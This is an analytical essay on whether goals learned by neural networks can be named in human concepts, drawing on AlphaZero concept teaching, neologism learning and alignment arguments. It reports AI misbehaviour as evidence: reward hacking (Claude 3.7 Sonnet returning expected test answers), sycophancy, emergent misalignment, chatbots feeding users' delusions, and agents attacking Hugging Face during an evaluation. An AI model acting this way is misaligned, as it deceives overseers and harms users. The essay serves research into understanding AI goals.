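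The counting example also contains a version of the grue problem. A child who has worked out "one", "two" and "three" has seen nothing to rule out a system in which the numbers start again after ten. Neither children nor their teachers draw that conclusion, so the examples are enough. But someone who learned a network's concept from a few examples might extend it differently from the network.

Whether Fodor or Carey is right matters less for naming goals than one might expect, because people acquired the concept of an electron either way. On Fodor's view, the concepts they were born with were enough to express it, while on Carey's, they added new ones. Neither theory establishes the limit on which concepts people can acquire, or whether a network's concepts are likely to lie beyond it.

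### Theories nobody had thought of

P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists miss serious rivals to their theories, citing cases in which the evidence already fit a theory that nobody had conceived. For example, the observations that supported Newton's theory of gravity in 1800 would have supported general relativity about equally well, but nobody thought of general relativity for another century.

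Stanford also studied theories of heredity in detail. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. A rival explanation is that parents and offspring resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, and the parent's body contributes nothing to that material. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered this kind of explanation, although it fitted what Darwin knew.

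These two examples support different conclusions. Darwin had the concept of a common cause, since anyone can see that two brothers may look alike without either causing the resemblance. He only failed to think of the hypothesis, as a CoinRun investigator might fail to think of the wall. General relativity needed a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had not developed by 1800, so the concepts were missing too. Stanford's record is therefore stronger evidence that people overlook hypotheses than that they lack the concepts to state them.

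His list also includes only theories that somebody eventually thought of. A theory that no human could ever conceive would not appear in the history of science, so we can't use that history to estimate how common such theories are.

### Made by people, for people

The precedent shows that people can move beyond the concepts they have, but the process was slow. The phlogiston theory dates from the early eighteenth century, and chemists did not abandon it until near the century's end. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that even Kitcher, who thinks new evidence in the 1780s defeated the theory, grants that it had at first fitted the facts about as well as Lavoisier's. Chemists argued for years even though much of that evidence concerned weight, which they could measure, such as the weight that metals gain when they turn into calx.

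Learning an existing concept is much quicker than developing a new one. Students learn the concept of force in a physics course, although it took leading seventeenth-century scientists to develop it. A trained network's concept already exists, so people trying to understand it are closer to students than to Newton, but they have no teacher who understands both the network's concepts and human ones.

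Priestley also wrote to be understood. He described his apparatus and gave his reasons, and he and his readers shared a language, the same senses and a lifetime of experience with the same ordinary objects. The students Kuhn describes need most of this shared background before their first lesson on force. A network that learned only from its own games has very little of it in common with humans.

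People who study neural networks do have one large advantage over historians, who can't ask Priestley what he would call a new gas. Researchers can give a network as many new cases as they like, and change its activations to see what it does.

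## Learning a machine's concept from examples and new words

Physics students learn what a force is from examples that a teacher chooses. When a concept exists only in a network, the network can supply the examples instead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four grandmasters could learn from examples supplied by a chess program.

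AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have.

### Finding something to teach

They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, given by a vector $v$. To find such vectors without human labels, they used AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero looks ahead along many lines of play and settles on one. If a concept made that line attractive, it should be more strongly present there than in a line AlphaZero rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_t^-$ those at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for

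$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

$\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so each concept involves few units. A vector of zeros satisfies the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum difference. Suppose the network had three units, and the chosen line exceeded the rejected one by (3, 1, −2) after one move and (3, −2, 1) after two. The first unit is higher both times, while the others are each higher once and lower once, so the method selects only the first unit.

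Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late by searching only positions where it disagreed with a clearly weaker version of itself. They then applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For each candidate concept, they collected positions that exemplify it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. To check that the student wasn't just getting better at chess in general, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

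The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the network's activations on human games, then from those on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score is only a rough guide to what people know. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so those games might be expected to fit them better than human games do. A concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also score as new.

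### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each player first tried to solve four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero preferred, but without a name or description of any concept. Finally, they tried new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

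| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely but plausible explanation.

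A bigger weakness is that the main text describes no control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests. The players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas anyway. Some of the later puzzles may also have been easier. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but the results only suggest that they did so by learning these particular concepts.

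One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that is hard to describe. In one example of the concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, waits for the opponent to drive it away with a pawn, and retreats. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which later lets AlphaZero give up its queen for two less valuable pieces. In another example, AlphaZero advances a pawn that was protecting its own king. Chess players already knew about provoked weaknesses and queen sacrifices, but not about combining them in this way. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common.

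If the player learned this concept, they learned it even though no one could state it. But two out of four is far from mastery, and nobody chose the test positions to distinguish AlphaZero's concept from a similar human one.

The 2023 version also describes a failure with a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a later position, because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero rated the rook defending that pawn as badly placed. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their usual principles more.

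These results don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. The first filter kept only concepts that one version of AlphaZero could learn from another. It probably discarded many useless directions and patterns that fit only a single position, but it would also have discarded any concept too hard to learn from examples. A network that shares AlphaZero's design may also easily learn some concepts that a person can't learn at all.

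AlphaZero's goal was to win, and these concepts were about how to win. But comparing chosen plans with rejected ones could also help researchers find an unfamiliar goal, because a goal makes an agent prefer some outcomes to others. A direction that separated chosen plans from rejected ones in every kind of situation would be a good candidate. The comparison needs a record of rejected plans, which AlphaZero's search provides. The CoinRun agent doesn't search, so researchers would have to generate the alternatives themselves.

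### A new word for a frozen model

Researchers can also ask a language model what a concept means. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed neologism learning, in which researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word as input. The other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

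Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They chose seven simple properties, such as flattery or being one sentence long. For each property, they made 2,100 examples, each pairing a response that had the property with a question that ended by asking for the kind of answer the new word named. Training adjusted the new word's embedding until including the word in a prompt produced such responses.

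They then asked the model what the word meant. One word stood for wrong answers, and the model had seen only examples of its use. The model described the answers this word produced as incomplete or incoherent, "like a digital shrug".

A model can make up a plausible explanation, so Hewitt and colleagues put the explanation into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. If $x$ is the average score on some measure, such as the number of sentences, the share of the effect is

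$$\frac{x - \text{ordinary responses}}{\text{training examples} - \text{ordinary responses}}$$

A score of 0% means that the model behaved as usual, and 100% means that its responses had the property as strongly as the training examples did.

| Property | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
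| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The average for the top synonym, as opposed to the best one, was only 25%.

The 83% average for long explanations is impressive but somewhat inflated, because scores above 100% offset failures elsewhere. Counting those scores as 100% lowers the average to 78%. Gemma also had help from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which wrote each explanation by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the word. Gemini could use the style of those answers as well as their content, so it might have identified flattery from a flattering answer that never mentioned it.

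An explanation can also have the right effect but get the meaning wrong. The explanation of the wrong-answer concept, for example, gives instructions to use random words, misspellings and unfinished sentences. Those instructions do produce wrong answers, but someone who relied on them wouldn't expect a wrong answer to be well written.

### A "lack" answer

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same request cut the median response from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

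Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models much as the new word does, though people wouldn't think the two were related. Someone asked for "a lack answer" would probably ask what that meant. Once told, they might see a connection, since a short answer lacks detail, but "lack" doesn't mean "brief" in English. Asking for "a record answer" had no effect, so an odd request isn't enough to shorten the response. The two models may share the association because Google built both, perhaps with similar training data.

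Other strange synonyms may come from the word used to initialize the new embedding, which Hewitt and colleagues copied from an existing word. For short answers they started from "accurate", and the trained word's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For frequent use of "like" they started from "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which recovered more than 5% of the effect. These four look like leftovers from the starting word, a possibility worth ruling out before concluding that a model has a strange concept.

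### Using a word without understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for responses that are more probable under Gemini than a reference response. People can state this rule, but they can't tell which responses satisfy it without running Gemini. With the trained word in its prompt, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

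The meaning of the word for "likelier" is less clear. The researchers trained it together with words for "short" and "numerical", and they argue that it doesn't just mean "short", because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for answers that were both numerical and likelier. But only 24% of those answers were likelier. The word for "short", used alone, produced likelier answers 72% of the time, slightly more often than the word trained for that purpose. The word for "likelier" may therefore work largely by shortening answers. It would serve fairly well to mean "what Gemini finds likely", except when the answer also had to be full of numbers.

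A new word lets people refer to a property and ask for it before they understand it. Cappelen and Dever made a similar complaint about "gloobish", though a trained word at least lets researchers produce new cases and study them.

### Signs that a concept is missing

Both teaching grandmasters and training a new word require examples, so someone first has to suspect that there is a concept to learn. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs that a set of known concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who thinks the earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who dives towards the earth's centre gets closer to both. The navigator can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

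Take two known concepts $r$ and $l$, and an unlabelled feature $j$ that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network. Let $s$ be the similarity between two of these, from −1 to 1, measured so that only differences that affect the network's prediction count. The three are "frustrated" if

$$\operatorname{sign}(s_{rl}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(s_{rj}\, s_{lj})$$

Depth opposes both distances, and the distances also oppose each other. These signs clash because two things that oppose a third would normally go together. The frustration score for two known concepts is the size of $s_{rj}s_{lj}$ for the feature $j$ that clashes with them most.

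Parisini and colleagues tested this on sarcastic headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. For each task, they trained one model with two human concepts and another with the same two plus a third. For headlines, the first two were positive and negative sentiment, and the third was sentiment intensity. The first two concepts were more frustrated when the third was missing. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten runs on overlapping parts of the same data.

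In both tests, the researchers withheld a familiar concept. They showed its effect by comparing a model that lacked it with one that had it, which would be impossible for a concept that nobody has. A high score alone is weak evidence of a missing concept, because the signs of correlations can conflict even when nothing is missing. For example, three ordinary properties can easily have correlations of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.5.

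The method's one practical advantage is that it identifies the feature that clashes most. Researchers could collect inputs that activate this feature and try to learn the concept from them, much as the grandmasters learned from positions. To look for an unfamiliar goal, they would need to measure similarity by what affects the agent's choices. They might find no clash if the goal's concept agreed with a human one throughout the data.

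### Asking another model

Activation oracles, the language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, don't need examples of the concept in advance. Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. For instance, they trained a model to give risky financial advice, then ran the original and trained versions on a harmless prompt. An oracle could identify the subject of the training from the difference. This is a promising way to look for a goal that nobody has guessed, because the comparison isolates what training changed. However, it requires a version of the model from before it acquired the goal, and the oracle still has to describe the change in existing words.

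Oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong, as Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues explain in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). An oracle can also work out the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which tells researchers nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text. Bauer and colleagues raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, by using better training questions, activations from more layers and some smaller changes. Their improved oracles still frequently invent details.

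Asking an oracle the same question several times helps identify reliable answers. In a test where oracles had to find secret words, they were right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the replies agreed, accuracy rose to 94%, but only 19% of the cases met that threshold.

This filter would probably work badly for a concept without a name. If no word fitted, the oracle might choose a different word with a similar meaning each time, and the filter would discard all its answers. Inconsistent answers could therefore be worth examining, although an oracle that had failed to read the activations would also answer inconsistently.

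### Which examples to use

A new word also inherits any ambiguity in its examples. Suppose researchers described where the original CoinRun agent ended up in its training levels and trained a language model's new word on those descriptions. The model might explain the word as "next to the coin", and that explanation would pass a test on more descriptions from the same levels. To catch the mistake, the researchers would need levels with the coin somewhere else, so someone would still have to think of moving it or run an automated search like the one used against KataGo.

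## The argument that learned goals will fall outside human concepts

Teaching examples and new words would be worth a lot of effort if trained systems usually had goals that people can't name. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something close to that. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, they guess that ChatGPT is pursuing a mix of things "too peculiar and complicated for any of us to guess at today", though they admit that this is speculation.

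### Five premises

Their reasons are spread over the supplement, but they come down to five premises:

1. Training rewards behaviour, so it doesn't settle which goal produces the behaviour.
2. Many different goals would produce the behaviour that training rewards.
3. Training tends to arrive at a goal that is simple in the network's own features.
4. Those features don't match human concepts.
5. The mismatch has large effects once the system acts in situations unlike its training.

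People disagree most about whether a network's features match human concepts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts aren't built from human concepts and that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstractions hypothesis, quotes this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He says their disagreement on this point accounts for most of the difference between his expectations and Yudkowsky's. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

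Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, guessed that beyond about human-level performance, models' concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien", according to Hubinger (2019) in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. Olah had found that concepts became clearer again in better models. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. He guessed that concepts would keep getting clearer until models reached about human level.

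Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views. The comparison of image classifiers supports only the part of the curve where concepts become clearer, and the part where they become alien is extrapolation. If Olah was right, though, finding familiar concepts in today's models wouldn't be much evidence about far more capable ones.

### Many goals for one behaviour

Language models learn partly from people's approval. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the training data fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you're helpful" equally well. They also mention beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. In the wild, a beaver that wanted to stop leaks would build much the same dam as one that wanted to silence running water.

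The number of goals that fit the training data can be enormous. In the example with red, round and big objects, there were 256 possible goals, and training on big objects alone left 16 that fitted perfectly. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds of object. Training on 99% of them would still leave over 10,000 kinds untested, so more than $2^{10{,}000}$ goals would fit.

But nearly all of those goals treat the untested objects at random, and no realistic training method would produce them. In CoinRun there were only a few serious candidates. So we can conclude little from the number of goals that fit without some account of which ones training favours.

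Developers can also influence a goal without changing the behaviour they reward. When they train a language model to write code with security holes, it may start saying in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to ask for insecure code. The model learns to write the same code, but the wider misalignment no longer appears.

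This result confirms that behaviour doesn't determine the goal, since the same code leads to different characters. It also shows that developers can influence which character results, but they have to foresee the wrong lesson before they can write a prompt that prevents it. Olah suggested grading how a network reached its answer as well as the answer itself. However, training could then produce a network that only appears right when inspected with the tool used for grading.

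### Easy steps and messy goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training favours goals that are simple for the network because it tends to take whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at that moment. They compare it to natural selection, which gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts long before any squirrel could have understood winter, because an urge was much easier to evolve than a brain that plans ahead. They think language models acquired an impulse to flatter people in the same way.

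But the easiest next step doesn't always lead to the simplest overall solution. Which step is easiest depends on what the network already contains, and a long series of easy steps can produce a complicated result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this outcome, and in *If AIs are trained on human data* they describe current systems as animated by "a complex tangle of machinery".

A goal can be messy and still fit human concepts. If it consisted of forty familiar impulses, people might never guess the whole list, but they could discover and name the impulses one at a time.

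A goal that depends on many features is more likely to include some part that matches no human concept. Suppose that 90% of a network's features match human concepts, and that a goal uses ten features chosen independently. The chance that all ten match is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so a network with mostly familiar features could often have a goal that people can't fully describe. The unmatched features might hardly affect what the system does, or they might determine its behaviour in the cases that matter most.

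### Whether the world supplies the concepts

Rohin Shah, who led the 2022 work on goal misgeneralisation, thinks the world largely determines which abstractions a learner finds. The early layers of image classifiers are some evidence for this, since they detect edges, curves and colours, but the later layers contain much stranger features. Shah thinks these are bad features that work only because the classifiers' task is so narrow, and that better training on a wider task should replace them.

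Some classifiers mistake a shiny dark stone for a sea lion, a mistake small children don't make even though they also know less than adults. This suggests that the classifiers' strange features aren't just bad versions of ours, and that concepts can differ in kind as well as in quality. However, children also differ from classifiers in their eyes, brains and experience. If the world contained groupings as useful as "tree" that no human could grasp, we wouldn't have noticed them, so not having found any doesn't show that there are none.

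Yudkowsky's more recent position is narrower than the 2022 quotation suggests. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, he writes that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern acting on the world, and most when they are reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might lack this concept because it might have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them.

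This narrower claim is still relevant because goals could well involve reflective concepts. But one English sentence is enough to describe the example. Another commenter suggests that where a person would think about willpower, an AI might think about power consumption or computing threads, and engineers already have words for both. People may have the words to describe a concept in a machine even if they lack that concept when thinking about their own minds.

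Wentworth illustrates the extreme position, which he doesn't hold, with an imaginary AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. It could predict what people will do without using the concept of a person. David Jilk, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, replies that a system with no grasp of human concepts couldn't learn from human books either, and would have to rebuild science from scratch. That would be slow, because experiments take time however fast the system thinks. His objection holds against a complete mismatch, but it doesn't rule out a system that understands our physics textbooks and still pursues something we have no word for.

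### Language models as characters

Language models seem to be the hardest case for the claim that networks have alien features, because people wrote most of the data these models learn from. Joe Carlsmith makes this objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. Carlsmith thinks this plausibly gives it many human-like representations, including of concepts such as "helpfulness", before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

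Marks and colleagues go further, arguing that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, because predicting a story or an online argument requires modeling the people in it. They argue that later training (post-training) mainly refines one of those characters, the Assistant, who answers users. They expect a model trained on a response to become more like the sort of character who would give it.

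This explains why training a model on insecure code can lead it to talk of harming people. Someone who quietly puts security holes in other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable. Training a model to use old-fashioned bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states. The same reasoning applies, because a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

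There is also evidence from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the Go researchers) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active when training made the model misaligned. The bad behaviour increased when the researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

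Other traits behave similarly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the pattern for "evil" breaks down into smaller features such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. These are all human concepts. If dangerous goals in language models come from characters of this kind, people should be able to name them with words like "ambition" and "resentment".

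Sometimes the character comes from fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought about Claude Opus 4's secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this, and think the model was drawing on well-known stories about AI.

### How far the characters go

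Yudkowsky and Soares aren't persuaded that LLMs will be like humans because they are trained on human data. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they distinguish the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many. An actor can play a hundred murderers without having their goals. If the predicting machinery had a goal of its own, someone could know all about the Assistant's character and still not know about that goal.

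Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. At one extreme of the range they describe, an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other, the network has no goals and only runs the character, like an operating system. In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism chooses among characters. Suppose post-training rewards keeping users engaged, and the network learns to switch characters whenever a user gets bored. The system as a whole then pursues engagement, even if none of its characters cares about it.

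One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's replies. They wrote a message in which a user offers a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a very harmful one if it lands tails, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's sentence about the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A preference for the harmless task also appeared across 50 versions of the message, whereas the pre-trained model usually gave each outcome about 50%. This preference can still be described in plain words, as can the engagement goal in the hypothetical example.

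The Assistant is also an unusual character. *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the persona it was supposed to adopt. The network had to infer what kind of person is always cheerful, never offends anyone and says that it has no feelings. Later models were trained on plenty of text about earlier chatbots, so they have a character to imitate, but that character isn't human.

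Reinforcement learning is a bigger challenge to the persona account. GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, while recent models are also trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as solving maths problems. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human character behind it. The more reinforcement learning a language model receives, the less its goals need to resemble anything in its pre-training data.

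It is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a language model learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression, not based on measurement, is that their account did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think it might fail for systems trained in settings very unlike human life, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data.

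They also identify a bias in their own evidence. Features that a network keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it develops later, in which case researchers would mostly find the ones from pre-training.

For language models, the claim that a network's features don't match human concepts looks weak at present. It is more plausible for systems that learn mainly by trial and error, and language models are becoming a little more like them.

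### Our values in its language, its goal in ours

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data makes human-like concepts more prominent in a network, but they argue that this doesn't help much because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". That argument is about whether an AI will share our values, which is a different question from whether we can name its goal.

Let $V$ be what people value and $g$ be the system's learned goal. With $N$ for the network's features and $H$ for human vocabulary, as before, the two questions concern different lengths:

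$$L_N(V) \quad \text{and} \quad L_H(g)$$

Wentworth describes the worry in terms of $L_N(V)$. If it is large, our values take a long time to state in the network's features, and training is unlikely to produce exactly those values. If $L_H(g)$ is large, the system's goal takes a long time to state in human words, and people are unlikely to guess it.

In the example with three features, suppose that people want red objects. "Red" takes ten literals to express in the network's features, so training that favours short goals will probably miss it. Training might instead produce the goal $w$, which means "big". The network would then have the wrong goal, even though people can express that goal in one short word.

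The imaginary machine whose only goal is paperclips is the same kind of case, and so are the examples in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Natural selection favoured nutrition and reproduction, and people ended up liking sugar. Squirrels hoard nuts, and chatbots flatter their users. In each case the goal differs from what the selection process favoured, but we can describe it in a few ordinary words. These examples support the claim that training often produces the wrong goal, but not the further claim that we won't be able to name it.

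### When the mismatch matters

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses the human diet to explain why he expects a small mismatch to grow. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat well, but the same taste led people to eat badly once they had invented Oreos and Doritos. New technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

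Carlsmith thinks this matters less for the systems people will build soon. He writes that we don't need AI systems that we'd be happy to see optimise extremely hard for their long-term goals. A system of intermediate ability could help with safety research while having slightly odd goals, as long as it wasn't in a position to remake the world to suit those goals.

That seems right about the most extreme outcomes, but a mismatch can do damage well before then. Yudkowsky and Soares point to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions in long conversations, even though the chatbots could explain why doing so was harmful. This harm did not require giving the chatbots unusual power, only that some users were in a state that training had rarely covered.

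New situations can also make a system hard to predict even when its goal has a name. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and greatly enjoy killing anteaters near a colony. The humans set up anteater farms and release anteaters beside the ants so that they always have more to kill. The ants have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them.

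Conitzer uses this to show how hard it would be to instruct a far more intelligent system. It also shows that a surprising plan is weak evidence of an unfamiliar goal. If the ants had any concepts, "kill anteaters" might be among them, so they could have named what the humans wanted without foreseeing the farms.

### Goals that people have found

If goals outside human concepts were common, we might expect investigators to have found some by now, but the goals they have identified in trained systems all have plain names.

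Researchers planted some of those goals. By 2019, Olah's team was using an exercise it called the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another tries to diagnose the change with interpretability tools alone. In a similar auditing study in 2025, Marks and others planted a goal in a language model by training it to exploit its scorers' supposed biases.

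Other goals emerged without anyone intending them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned a test's expected answers instead of solving the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

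| System | Goal that people attribute to it | Where the words came from |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Go right | The researchers' list of candidates |
| Language model in the 2025 auditing study | Exploit the scorers' supposed biases | The developers, who planted the goal |
| ChatGPT | Flatter the user | People who read its replies |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Make the tests pass | People who read its code |
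| OpenAI's agents | Understand the scorer | The agents' messages and written reasoning |

This record shows that some unintended goals are easy to name, even in very capable systems. The METR case is the most informative, because the agents were recent and nobody had planted the goal. But METR qualified its finding with the word "seemed", and an agent's written reasoning might leave out part of what drives its behavior.

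### Why every known goal has a name

The right-hand column of the table suggests another explanation for the plain names, which is that we learned of each goal through somebody's words. Developers have to describe a goal before they can plant it, and an investigator who reads an agent's reasoning will find the motives that the agent put into English. Shah and colleagues chose only examples where they could attribute a goal to the system, which has the same effect. If nobody can say what goal a system is pursuing, people will probably report a malfunction or nothing at all.

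A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of learned goals that have no human name. Suppose that investigators identify and report a share $r_n$ of the goals with names and a share $r_u$ of those without. Among reported goals, the share without a name is

$$\frac{p\, r_u}{p\, r_u + (1-p)\, r_n}$$

If half of all goals had no name, and investigators reported 50% of the nameable goals but only 2% of the others, about 4% of reported goals would lack a name. Twenty reports in a row would then all have plain names about 46% of the time. If investigators reported both kinds equally often, the chance would be about one in a million. Twenty familiar goals in a row would therefore be strong evidence against half of all goals being nameless if both kinds were reported equally often, but almost no evidence if nameless goals were reported that rarely. Nobody knows which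 case is closer to the truth.

The literature may already contain exceptions under other headings. Yudkowsky and Soares list some odd behaviour without attributing it to a goal. For example, GPT-5 wrote passages that they consider terrible but other language models rated as delightful. Perhaps its training rewarded a standard of good prose that language models share and people don't. If so, "it writes what language models like" would be true but wouldn't help a person predict the next sentence. The passages might also just be bad writing that flawed judges failed to catch, and nobody has shown that they reflect a goal.

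### Measuring what a name leaves out

A better record would include every system tested, whether or not anyone could name its goal. Researchers would choose the systems in advance, write down their best hypothesis about each system's goal, and use it to predict what the system does in new situations. Then they would report how much of its behaviour they failed to predict.

Raw accuracy isn't enough, because some choices are easy to guess and others are partly random. Let $A$ be the accuracy of predictions from the named goal and $B$ the accuracy of guessing. Let $C$ be the best accuracy anyone could achieve, which researchers can estimate by repeating each situation many times and counting how often the system makes its own most common choice. The share of predictable behaviour that the name leaves out is

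$$\frac{C - A}{C - B}$$

For an agent with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. If the named goal predicted 81% of its choices and the ceiling was 95%, the name would leave out 14 of the 70 percentage points between guessing and the ceiling, a score of 20%. If nobody could suggest a goal that predicted a system's choices better than guessing, the system would score 100% and stay in the record.

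The score would depend heavily on the situations tested. On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" would leave out almost nothing. Researchers would also need unusual situations, preferably including some found by an automated search for failed predictions, so that the test wasn't limited to situations they had thought of.

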